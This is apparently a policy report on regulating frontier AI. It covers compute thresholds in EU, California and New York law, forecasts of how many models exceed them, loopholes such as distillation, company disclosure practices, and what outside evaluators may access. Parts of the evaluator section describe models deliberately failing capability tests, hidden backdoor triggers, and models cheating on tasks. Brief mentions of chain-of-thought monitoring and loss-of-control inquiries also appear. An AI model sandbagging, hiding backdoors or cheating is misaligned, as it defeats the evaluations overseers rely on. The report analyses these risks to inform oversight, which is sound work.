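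Advocates reply that the regulator does not have to do all the work. The EU can keep a standing list of outside experts and appoint them as needed, and private auditors could carry out most routine assessments. New York will make large developers pay its office's running costs, which at least protects the budget. But a regulator that hires experts still has to understand their reports well enough to act on them and to defend its decision in court if the company challenges it.

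The shortage of expertise also supports a simple trigger. An official can check whether a model's reported training compute exceeds 10^26 operations without knowing how to elicit dangerous abilities from it. The few available experts can then be reserved for the models above the threshold.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul raised a related complaint about the RAISE Act. She signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the law into line with California's. Companies that operate in both states can therefore follow much the same rules.

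### One federal law or fifty state laws

Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one law than many, which is the main reason for letting a federal law override the states. But states can evidently coordinate without being forced to, which weakens the case for an override. The two states already use nearly identical definitions, and both let their agencies accept federal incident reports in place of state ones where the federal rules are at least as strict. California must also try to align its definitions with any that federal law adopts.

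A third state could choose a different threshold or demand its own audits, so a developer might need several audits of the same model. Whether Congress should override state laws depends on what would replace them. The state laws mostly require disclosure, so a federal law with binding standards and independent audits would add more protection than it removed. A federal duty of care with no requirement to publish anything could leave the public knowing less than it does now.

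Even a law that combined all three instruments would not require anyone to examine a dangerous model below its threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until then, the law only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models.

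## How fast fixed thresholds go out of date

The number of dangerous models a compute threshold misses depends partly on the threshold's age. A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more compute every year, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are well behind the best. Developers also learn to get more from each operation, so models below the threshold gain abilities that once required a model above it.

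A regulator with too many unremarkable models to review would want to raise the threshold, while one worried about missing dangerous models would want to lower it.

### Too many models above the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds. It first projects that the total compute devoted to AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023, with the projection given three times the weight. The forecast then assigns 40 per cent of total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training compute among large and small models much as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest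 accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

The forecasters ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. These are their median results:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

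If the threshold moved with the largest model, as in the last row, the number of models covered would hardly change from year to year. But the table makes the contrast look bigger than it is, because the first two rows count every model ever released above the threshold, while the last counts only one year's releases. In 2028 alone, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25, roughly three times as many as a relative threshold would cover.

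When the forecasters applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90 per cent ranges, but they had used data from the same years to build the forecast, which weakens the test. A count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, is a better test. Its latest published list, which seems to stop in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25. The forecast's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is very close to what it implied for mid-2025. The list is too old to test the forecast's figure of 77 for the end of 2026.

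The count of 33 is uncertain because Epoch had precise estimates for only nine of these models and could not rule out that another 22 had also crossed the threshold. Where developers had published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, over the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Outsiders can therefore follow the general trend but cannot reliably tell which models near the threshold have crossed it.

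Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projection for 2027 ranged from about 10 models in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment to about 80 in an optimistic one. The exact numbers are therefore very uncertain, but the count grew quickly in every scenario.

Not all of these models will concern the EU, since some Chinese models never reach the European market and video generators may not count as general-purpose AI. Still, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit at the EU's AI Office had only 36 staff when enforcement began. If the forecast is right and most of the models are on sale in Europe, there would be about two models per staff member at the end of 2026 and between four and five at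 the end of 2028.

Companies can ask the European Commission to exempt a model that crosses the threshold. The company has to prove its case, and the Commission considers both the model's capabilities and how far its compute exceeds the threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But deciding dozens of these cases individually would take up much of the time that a simple number should save officials.

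Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would give the Commission about two years of relief. On the median forecast, 81 models will exceed 10^26 at the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

### Capable models below the line

Suppose a model needs 10^25 operations to acquire some ability, and better training methods cut the required compute by two-thirds each year. A developer could train a model with the same ability using 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, far below the EU's threshold.

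A tripling of efficiency each year is close to a much-cited estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the developer in the example would need about 1.3 × 10^24 operations after two years, compared with 3.6 × 10^23 at the five-month rate and 3 × 10^24 at the fourteen-month rate. These figures describe pre-training, so they leave out most of the gains developers have since made by training models to reason.

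How long a threshold continues to cover an ability depends on how much compute the first model with that ability used:

years until the threshold misses it = log(C / T) ÷ log(r)

If the first model able to carry out serious cyberattacks took 10^27 operations to train, and the compute needed for the same ability halved every eight months, that ability would take less than 10^26 operations after about 2.2 years and less than 10^25 after about 4.4. Setting the threshold ten times lower would therefore extend coverage by about 2.2 years.

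Compute thresholds are still partly useful as long as new dangers appear first in the largest models. The threshold then covers the first model with a dangerous ability, and the government has a few years to prepare before cheaper models have the same ability. By then some abilities will no longer matter much. Few people would worry today about a new model that could only do what GPT-4 did in 2023. But other abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, might be as dangerous in a cheap model as they were in the first expensive one.

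### Ability that training compute does not capture

The defence assumes that efficiency improves steadily across the industry. A single developer can also get much more ability from a modest training run, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways of doing so.

The most important way to improve a model's results without more training is to use more compute when it answers. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less compute in training. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^27. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved one would cost between $1 and $10. That is too much for casual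 questions from millions of users, but a criminal looking for a single valuable software flaw would pay it.

Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The new model, or student, needs less training to reach a given level of capability because it learns from the answers of a capable model, the teacher. With a tenfold saving, the largest Pistillo and Villalobos allow for, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could be as capable as a model that would ordinarily need 2 × 10^25. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate artificial training data, but generating the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher did.

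Heavy training after the main run also weakens the link between compute and capability. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of models before and after fine-tuning, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics. Fine-tuning added less than 10 per cent to the compute in every case but could greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. A regulator who counts those extra operations will therefore still miss most of the improvement. Fine-tuning usually does little for a model's general ability, however, so it is a more serious problem for a law concerned with one dangerous skill than for one concerned with overall capability.

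Finally, a developer can save between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute by enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it instead of starting again. A model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 operations from scratch would still cross the EU's threshold with the smallest saving, but with the largest it would need only 3.6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold.

### Closing the loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for gaps in the EU's Act and in Biden's executive order, which was still in force when they wrote:

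| Technique | Gap in the law | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The US order did not make clear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Neither text made clear what happens when the starting model is below the threshold | Allow for a saving of up to tenfold |
| Enlarging a model | Neither text covered cases where both the old and new models are below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76% |
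| More compute per answer | Neither text counted it | Include it in the calculation |

Fine-tuning is the easiest of these to deal with, and both California and New York now count it toward their thresholds. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model could also take on legal duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office proposed in 2025 that anyone who used more than a third of 10^25 operations to modify a systemic-risk model should count as its provider, though the office knew of no modification that large.

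The other fixes would complicate the threshold more. If regulators multiplied the compute of every distilled model by ten, they would cover many weak models whose developers had saved much less than tenfold. Compute per answer is harder still to include, because a customer can decide after release how long the model should work on a problem. Developers would then no longer know early whether the threshold applied to them.

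A ban on deliberate evasion would have almost no effect on the problem. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, and longer reasoning makes them more useful, so companies would do both even if there were no threshold.

### How the EU can change its number

The Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have at least three months to object.

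Article 51 requires such changes only "when necessary" and sets no date, so the Commission largely decides when it must act. The article also doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a revision, but better algorithms could justify a lower threshold (because less compute now produces a dangerous model) or a higher one (because the best models have become more capable).

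The Commission can also designate individual models using criteria in an annex to the Act, which it can update, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. For a small but dangerous model, designation is better than lowering the threshold because the Commission can add that model without covering hundreds of harmless ones. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered at least 324 models in May 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

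### Two years of requests

In January 2025, France asked for a new threshold by 2 August, when the rules for general-purpose models would begin to apply, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. By July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

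The Commission had expert advice on training compute thresholds. Its research centre had assembled a pool of experts in September 2024, and one of their six reports dealt specifically with the subject (European Commission, 2025). In February 2026, an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Yet in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

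The threshold appears unchanged as of early December 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not mention a new one, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a delegated act since. It also has not officially confirmed designating any model below 10^25.

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, in June 2026, about ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members have since contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into recent loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November they were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects. The panel may yet become a good source of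 alerts about small, dangerous models, but it did not exist for most of the time the threshold has been in place.

Companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply, so regulators have good reason to be cautious about changing thresholds and to announce changes early. But this hardly justifies leaving a threshold in place for years after governments and experts have asked for a new one.

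### Revision by timetable

The simplest solution is to set dates for revising the threshold. California and New York do this in part by having state agencies recommend changes every year, though their legislatures can ignore them. A stricter law could raise the threshold automatically unless the regulator objected by a certain date. An outdated threshold would then no longer stay in place just because nobody acted, and companies could anticipate the next change.

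Raising the threshold automatically would keep it from covering too many models, but would not account for gains in training efficiency. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, addressed efficiency by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, for example, might have met that standard. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and benchmarks go out of date. The legislature dropped the idea from the final version.

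### Thresholds that follow the largest model

With a relative threshold, a regulator might identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests such a scheme and forecasts that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a small office could handle.

The regulator would need to know how much compute the largest model used, which frontier developers often keep secret. As with Hooker's index, a rival's release could also change who is covered, and here that could happen while a developer was still planning a training run.

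A more serious weakness is that a relative threshold makes it easier for dangerous models to escape. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so the threshold would rise tenfold in about 18 months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, developers would also get about 2.8 times as much from each operation every year. A model just below the threshold would therefore have about 13 times the effective compute of one just below it a year earlier. Under a fixed threshold, the increase would be only 2.8-fold.

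Whether this matters depends on why the government wants a threshold. A relative threshold is useful for finding models that might have new abilities, but it is a poor way to track a known danger, because a model that can help make a weapon does not become safer when another developer trains a larger one.

### Thresholds based on the company

A law could also cover developers based on their total spending on AI, regardless of what they spent on any one model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) notes that commentators were already discussing rules focused on developers in early 2025 as an alternative to counting compute. California and New York have partly adopted this approach by adding a revenue test for their heavier duties.

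A threshold based on a company's total compute bill would count distillation, fine-tuning and the compute its models use to answer, so the company could not escape it by moving work from one category to another. It would also cover models that the company uses internally. And there are far fewer companies than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI had trained eight of them.

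A fixed spending threshold would go out of date too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded the company in 2023, but by late 2026 it was spending that much about every ten days. Falling hardware prices and better training methods would also let smaller companies do more without reaching the threshold.

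Company-based thresholds would have to exclude spending unrelated to frontier AI, such as what a cloud business spends on chips it rents to customers. They would also miss a small developer that distilled a powerful model cheaply. They are better at identifying organisations that need regular supervision than at finding every dangerous model, so they would work best alongside a compute threshold and a power to designate individual models.

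### Is the threshold itself at fault?

The number of models above the EU's threshold is growing mainly because the Commission has not kept the threshold up to date. The increase was predictable from the growth in compute, and the Commission has had the power to respond since before the rules applied. The EU's experience shows that a power to revise is not enough when the law sets no deadline for using it. Critics who call fixed thresholds unworkable are right about how the EU has run this one, but a timetable for revision would fix much of what they complain about.

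Even frequent revision cannot solve the problem of capable models below the threshold, because the threshold measures only training compute. A lower threshold would catch some of these models but also cover many more harmless ones, and no threshold on training compute can account for how much compute a customer will later spend on an answer. Regulators need another way to learn about these models, and voluntary documentation can provide it only if developers report the abilities that would bring them extra duties.

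## What companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what AI companies publish about their models. It scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail. Thirty-four indicators cover how the company built the model (data, computing power, cost), 30 cover the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards), and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and for what.

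For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies. Seven reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

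The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two start-ups that sell to businesses. Anthropic came next with 46. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pre-training run, so it probably had less to lose by describing its methods than a frontier developer would.

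### What frontier developers disclose least

The five Frontier Model Forum members that the Index covers all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

The table gives the percentage of available points that each of the five earned on some of the main topics:

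| Topic | Average of all 13 companies | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Compute | 26 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| How people use the model | 25 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Risks | 32 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Rules for users | 69 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
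| **Overall score** | **41** | **39** | **46** | **41** | **31** | **35** |

Companies were most secretive about training data, compute and how people use their models. The most secretive companies also developed the models that used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

The overall score is a poor guide to how much a company reveals about risk, because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing how much water a training run used earns the same one point as disclosing the results of risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on the Index's compute indicators but well above average on risks and safeguards. More worryingly, only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch, while 12 published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues say this is because good capability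 results attract customers, while risk results may help someone sue the company.

### Has disclosure got worse?

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but only nine of them stayed the same in 2025. The researchers added 55 new indicators and made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

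The set of companies changed as well. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, and the harder indicators may account for some of that drop. The four newcomers averaged less than 22, which pulled the overall average down further. Some returning companies' scores changed much more than the average, with Mistral losing 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31.

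Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously published, which is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs put its training compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither company gave the same information about its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score.

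A 2026 edition of the Index does not seem to have appeared by early December. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), published in November, still relies on the 2025 results. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) avoids the problem of changing indicators by applying the same questions about pre-training to successive releases, but it covers much less than the Index.

The EU's AI Act has since led companies to disclose somewhat more about training data, the topic on which they had disclosed least. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data. A few days after enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had complied. By its preliminary count, about a third of the summaries were still missing.

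### When silence pays

In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, suspicious buyers force almost every firm to disclose. Two later models explain why some firms can safely stay silent even when buyers are rational. The earlier example, where firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, illustrates both.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of disclosing, such as the value of what rivals learn. Let that cost be worth 10 points to the firm. A firm with a score of *q* then gets *q* − 10 if it discloses. If every firm below *q* is silent, buyers expect a silent firm to score *q*/2. The firm that is indifferent between the two has:

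q − 10 = q/2, so q = 20

Firms that score below 20 do not disclose their scores. Buyers correctly infer that these firms score 10 on average, but they cannot tell a firm that scores 19 from one that scores 1. The cutoff is always twice the cost of disclosure.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye assumed that disclosure was free but that buyers could not be sure the firm had anything to disclose. Take 200 firms, of which 100 never ran the safety test. These untested firms average 50. Of the 100 that did run it, *q* have scores below *q*, and they average *q*/2. A tested firm is indifferent when its score equals the average of everyone who is silent:

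(100 × 50 + q × q/2) ÷ (100 + q) = q, so q ≈ 41

Tested firms that score below about 41 can therefore keep quiet and be mistaken for firms that never ran the test. Even if buyers think there is only a 10 per cent chance that a firm never ran the test, tested firms that score below about 24 keep quiet.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. A reader could not tell from this whether DeepSeek had never tested R1 for these risks or had tested it and withheld results it disliked.

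A government could remove this excuse by requiring developers to run a given test and report that they had run it, even if they could keep the result private. Everyone would then know that a silent firm was withholding a result. With both the 10-point cost of disclosure and the 50 per cent doubt about whether a firm has tested, tested firms that score below about 52 stay silent. The requirement would lower that cutoff to 20. The law should require the test itself, because a law that only made companies publish whatever results they had would give a careless developer a reason not to test.

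California's SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it requires summaries to include the results of risk assessments. But the text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, refers to assessments under the developer's own framework. If a developer leaves a risk out of its framework, readers may still not know whether the developer tested for that risk.

### Late and missing system cards

Several companies withheld or delayed whole documents in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Its spokesperson told reporters on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that it had not appeared a week later. Google eventually published a short card and said it would produce a fuller report once per model family. A governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original. The longer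 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have come out in late June, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after launch. It decided not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That description may have been fair, but OpenAI was applying its own threshold. If the law had set a numerical threshold, outsiders could at least have disputed whether the model met it.

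xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dye's model does not explain this silence, because xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations, as Fortune (2025) noted. Buyers therefore had reason to think that results existed, and in theory they should have assumed the worst. xAI evidently thought it could afford that, which fits the laboratory finding that people are not suspicious enough of silence.

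In the best-documented case from 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and may have broken California's AI safety law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the complaint, which came eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a long system card. A long document can make such a gap harder to notice, because readers have to know what the company promised before they can see what is missing.

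Companies can also change a model after publishing its card. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on what they disclose about such changes. It cautions that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence and does not prove misconduct, which is also a sensible way to read the Transparency Index.

### Results without the conditions of the test

A company can publish a result and still leave out what readers need to interpret it. Only two of the 13 companies in the Index released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for anyone else to check those results.

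None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, including all 40 that appeared with their answers in its training text. It would then have answered only 40 of the other 60 correctly, or 67 per cent, and this lower figure is the better guide to how it will handle new problems.

Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely allow a reader to judge whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Sometimes the published test conditions are reassuring. In a November 2025 update, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but had not evaluated the model for chemical risks. Readers therefore know that the biological results apply to the released model and that they should not treat those results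 as evidence about chemical weapons.

According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's documentation, the company has disclosed less in some respects as its products have become more sophisticated, which makes it harder to compare one generation of models with the next. These omissions would also make it harder for a regulator to work out how quickly a danger is growing.

### Publishing the best of many scores

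Selective disclosure is easiest to measure on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Among models tested between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

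Reporting only the best variant's score inflates results even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two identical models will on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. This supports their argument, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from the error.

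The size of the benefit is less certain. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. Singh and colleagues also could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they cannot say how much Llama 4 gained. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The main finding doesn't depend on any of these points, because the best of several noisy scores will be too high on average.

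Hooker, one of the paper's senior authors, would partly replace compute thresholds with an index that includes test scores. Her study shows how developers might game such an index. Companies on a leaderboard want a high score, but one trying to avoid regulation could run the test 27 times and report the lowest score. With the same random error, its model would look about 20 points less capable than it was. A regulator that used test scores as a threshold would therefore need a record of every run. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three.

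### Good reasons to withhold

Some secrecy protects the public, such as when a company keeps attackers from learning how its biological-weapons filter works. Google told the Index's researchers that revealing its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them, and that compute figures, combined with other details, might help someone reverse-engineer its models.

Other reasons mainly protect the company. Developers facing copyright claims have an obvious motive to withhold information about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. For 27 of the 100 indicators, the explanation recorded for Anthropic is the same general statement that the information is proprietary. Security is often a reason to withhold only the details. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they prevent theft of their models' weights, and Wan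 and colleagues believe that companies can publish such descriptions with little or no harm to security.

The usual reply is that regulators and auditors can receive information that the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary. California already takes this approach to catastrophic risks from internal deployment, which large developers normally report to the state every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly proposes giving only qualified third parties the most sensitive details of evidence about whether a model's written reasoning remains useful for monitoring it. It adds that companies may be more willing to pay to preserve this kind of monitoring if shared disclosure shows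 that their rivals are doing so too.

In Verrecchia's model, confidentiality helps by lowering the cost of disclosure. If showing its result to an auditor cost a firm 2 points instead of 10, and buyers trusted the auditor's public verdict, only firms with results below 4 would stay silent.

Training compute is probably the easiest information for companies to disclose. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute they used for each model and could publish the figures immediately. Google's worry about rivals is a reason to hesitate before publishing them, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential. The same is true of dangerous-capability test results, which a regulator needs far more than the public does.

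If a company discloses information only to an auditor, however, researchers and journalists cannot check it for mistakes as they can with a published system card. The public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement.

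## What evaluators are allowed to see, and who chooses them

An evaluator who has spent a week sending prompts to a model knows far less about it than one who has retrained a copy and read the developer's test records. In most cases the developer chooses the evaluators and decides how much they can see.

### From black box to white box

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides what a company can give evaluators into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the model's output, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and lets them fine-tune a copy on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change everything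 inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer), and retrain it towards any goal they choose.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, which they match to standards in the EU's Code of Practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What an evaluator can conclude | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
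| 1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | Minimal: the system prompt, yes-or-no statements about the company's own tests, and more detail on safeguards | The model has the dangers she managed to bring out; finding none gives only basic assurance | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial: also the settings used in deployment and the methods behind the company's tests | Whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, and how likely rare outputs are | "The state of the art" |
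| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive: also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the filters' thresholds | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do, and whether the company's records support its claims | "More innovative" methods |

Suppose a model fails every exercise in a hacking test. At level 1, the evaluator can report that her prompts did not elicit the ability, but she may not be able to tell whether the model lacks it or is failing deliberately. At level 2, she can fine-tune a copy on a few solved exercises. If its scores on the others jump, the model probably already had the ability. At level 3, she can also search the activations for signs of deliberate failure and read the transcripts of the company's own hacking tests. She still cannot rule out an ability that nobody has elicited.

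The access levels describe what an evaluator can use, while Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels describe how much confidence her conclusion deserves.

### Why shallow access misses dangers

The main cost of shallow access is false negatives, real dangers that the tests miss because the evaluator never hit on the right prompt.

If one prompt in 10,000 sets off a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator who tries 5,000 prompts at random has a 61 per cent chance of missing it:

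(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

With 20,000 prompts the chance falls to 14 per cent. But random prompts are almost useless for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. A trigger made of three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of a trillion combinations. An evaluator trying a million a day would need about 2,700 years to test them all.

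In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on black-box tests. As Charnock and colleagues (who include Casper) summarise it, such tests have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to find. A model might usually refuse a request but give a 0.1 per cent probability to a first word that leads it to comply. An evaluator who sees only the outputs would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to observe this, while one who sees the probabilities could notice it on the first attempt.

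The evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed one. It would probably help with closed models too, but nobody has measured how many dangers missed by black-box testers it would uncover in a frontier model.

Evaluators also need information to interpret their results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator's conclusions can therefore depend partly on the developer's own measurements.

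### What counts as "appropriate"

The EU's Code requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. It mentions the three standards in the table, and Charnock and colleagues had to infer what each would mean in practice. For example, the Code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a model after release access to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar.

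That is a sensible reading, but they accept that others are possible. They also warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply with the Code. "Best practice" also depends on what companies already do, so the minimum might fall if they all became more secretive.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 access today. They cite separate precedents. For example, OpenAI made fine-tuning and token probabilities available in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the British and American institutes details of safeguards.

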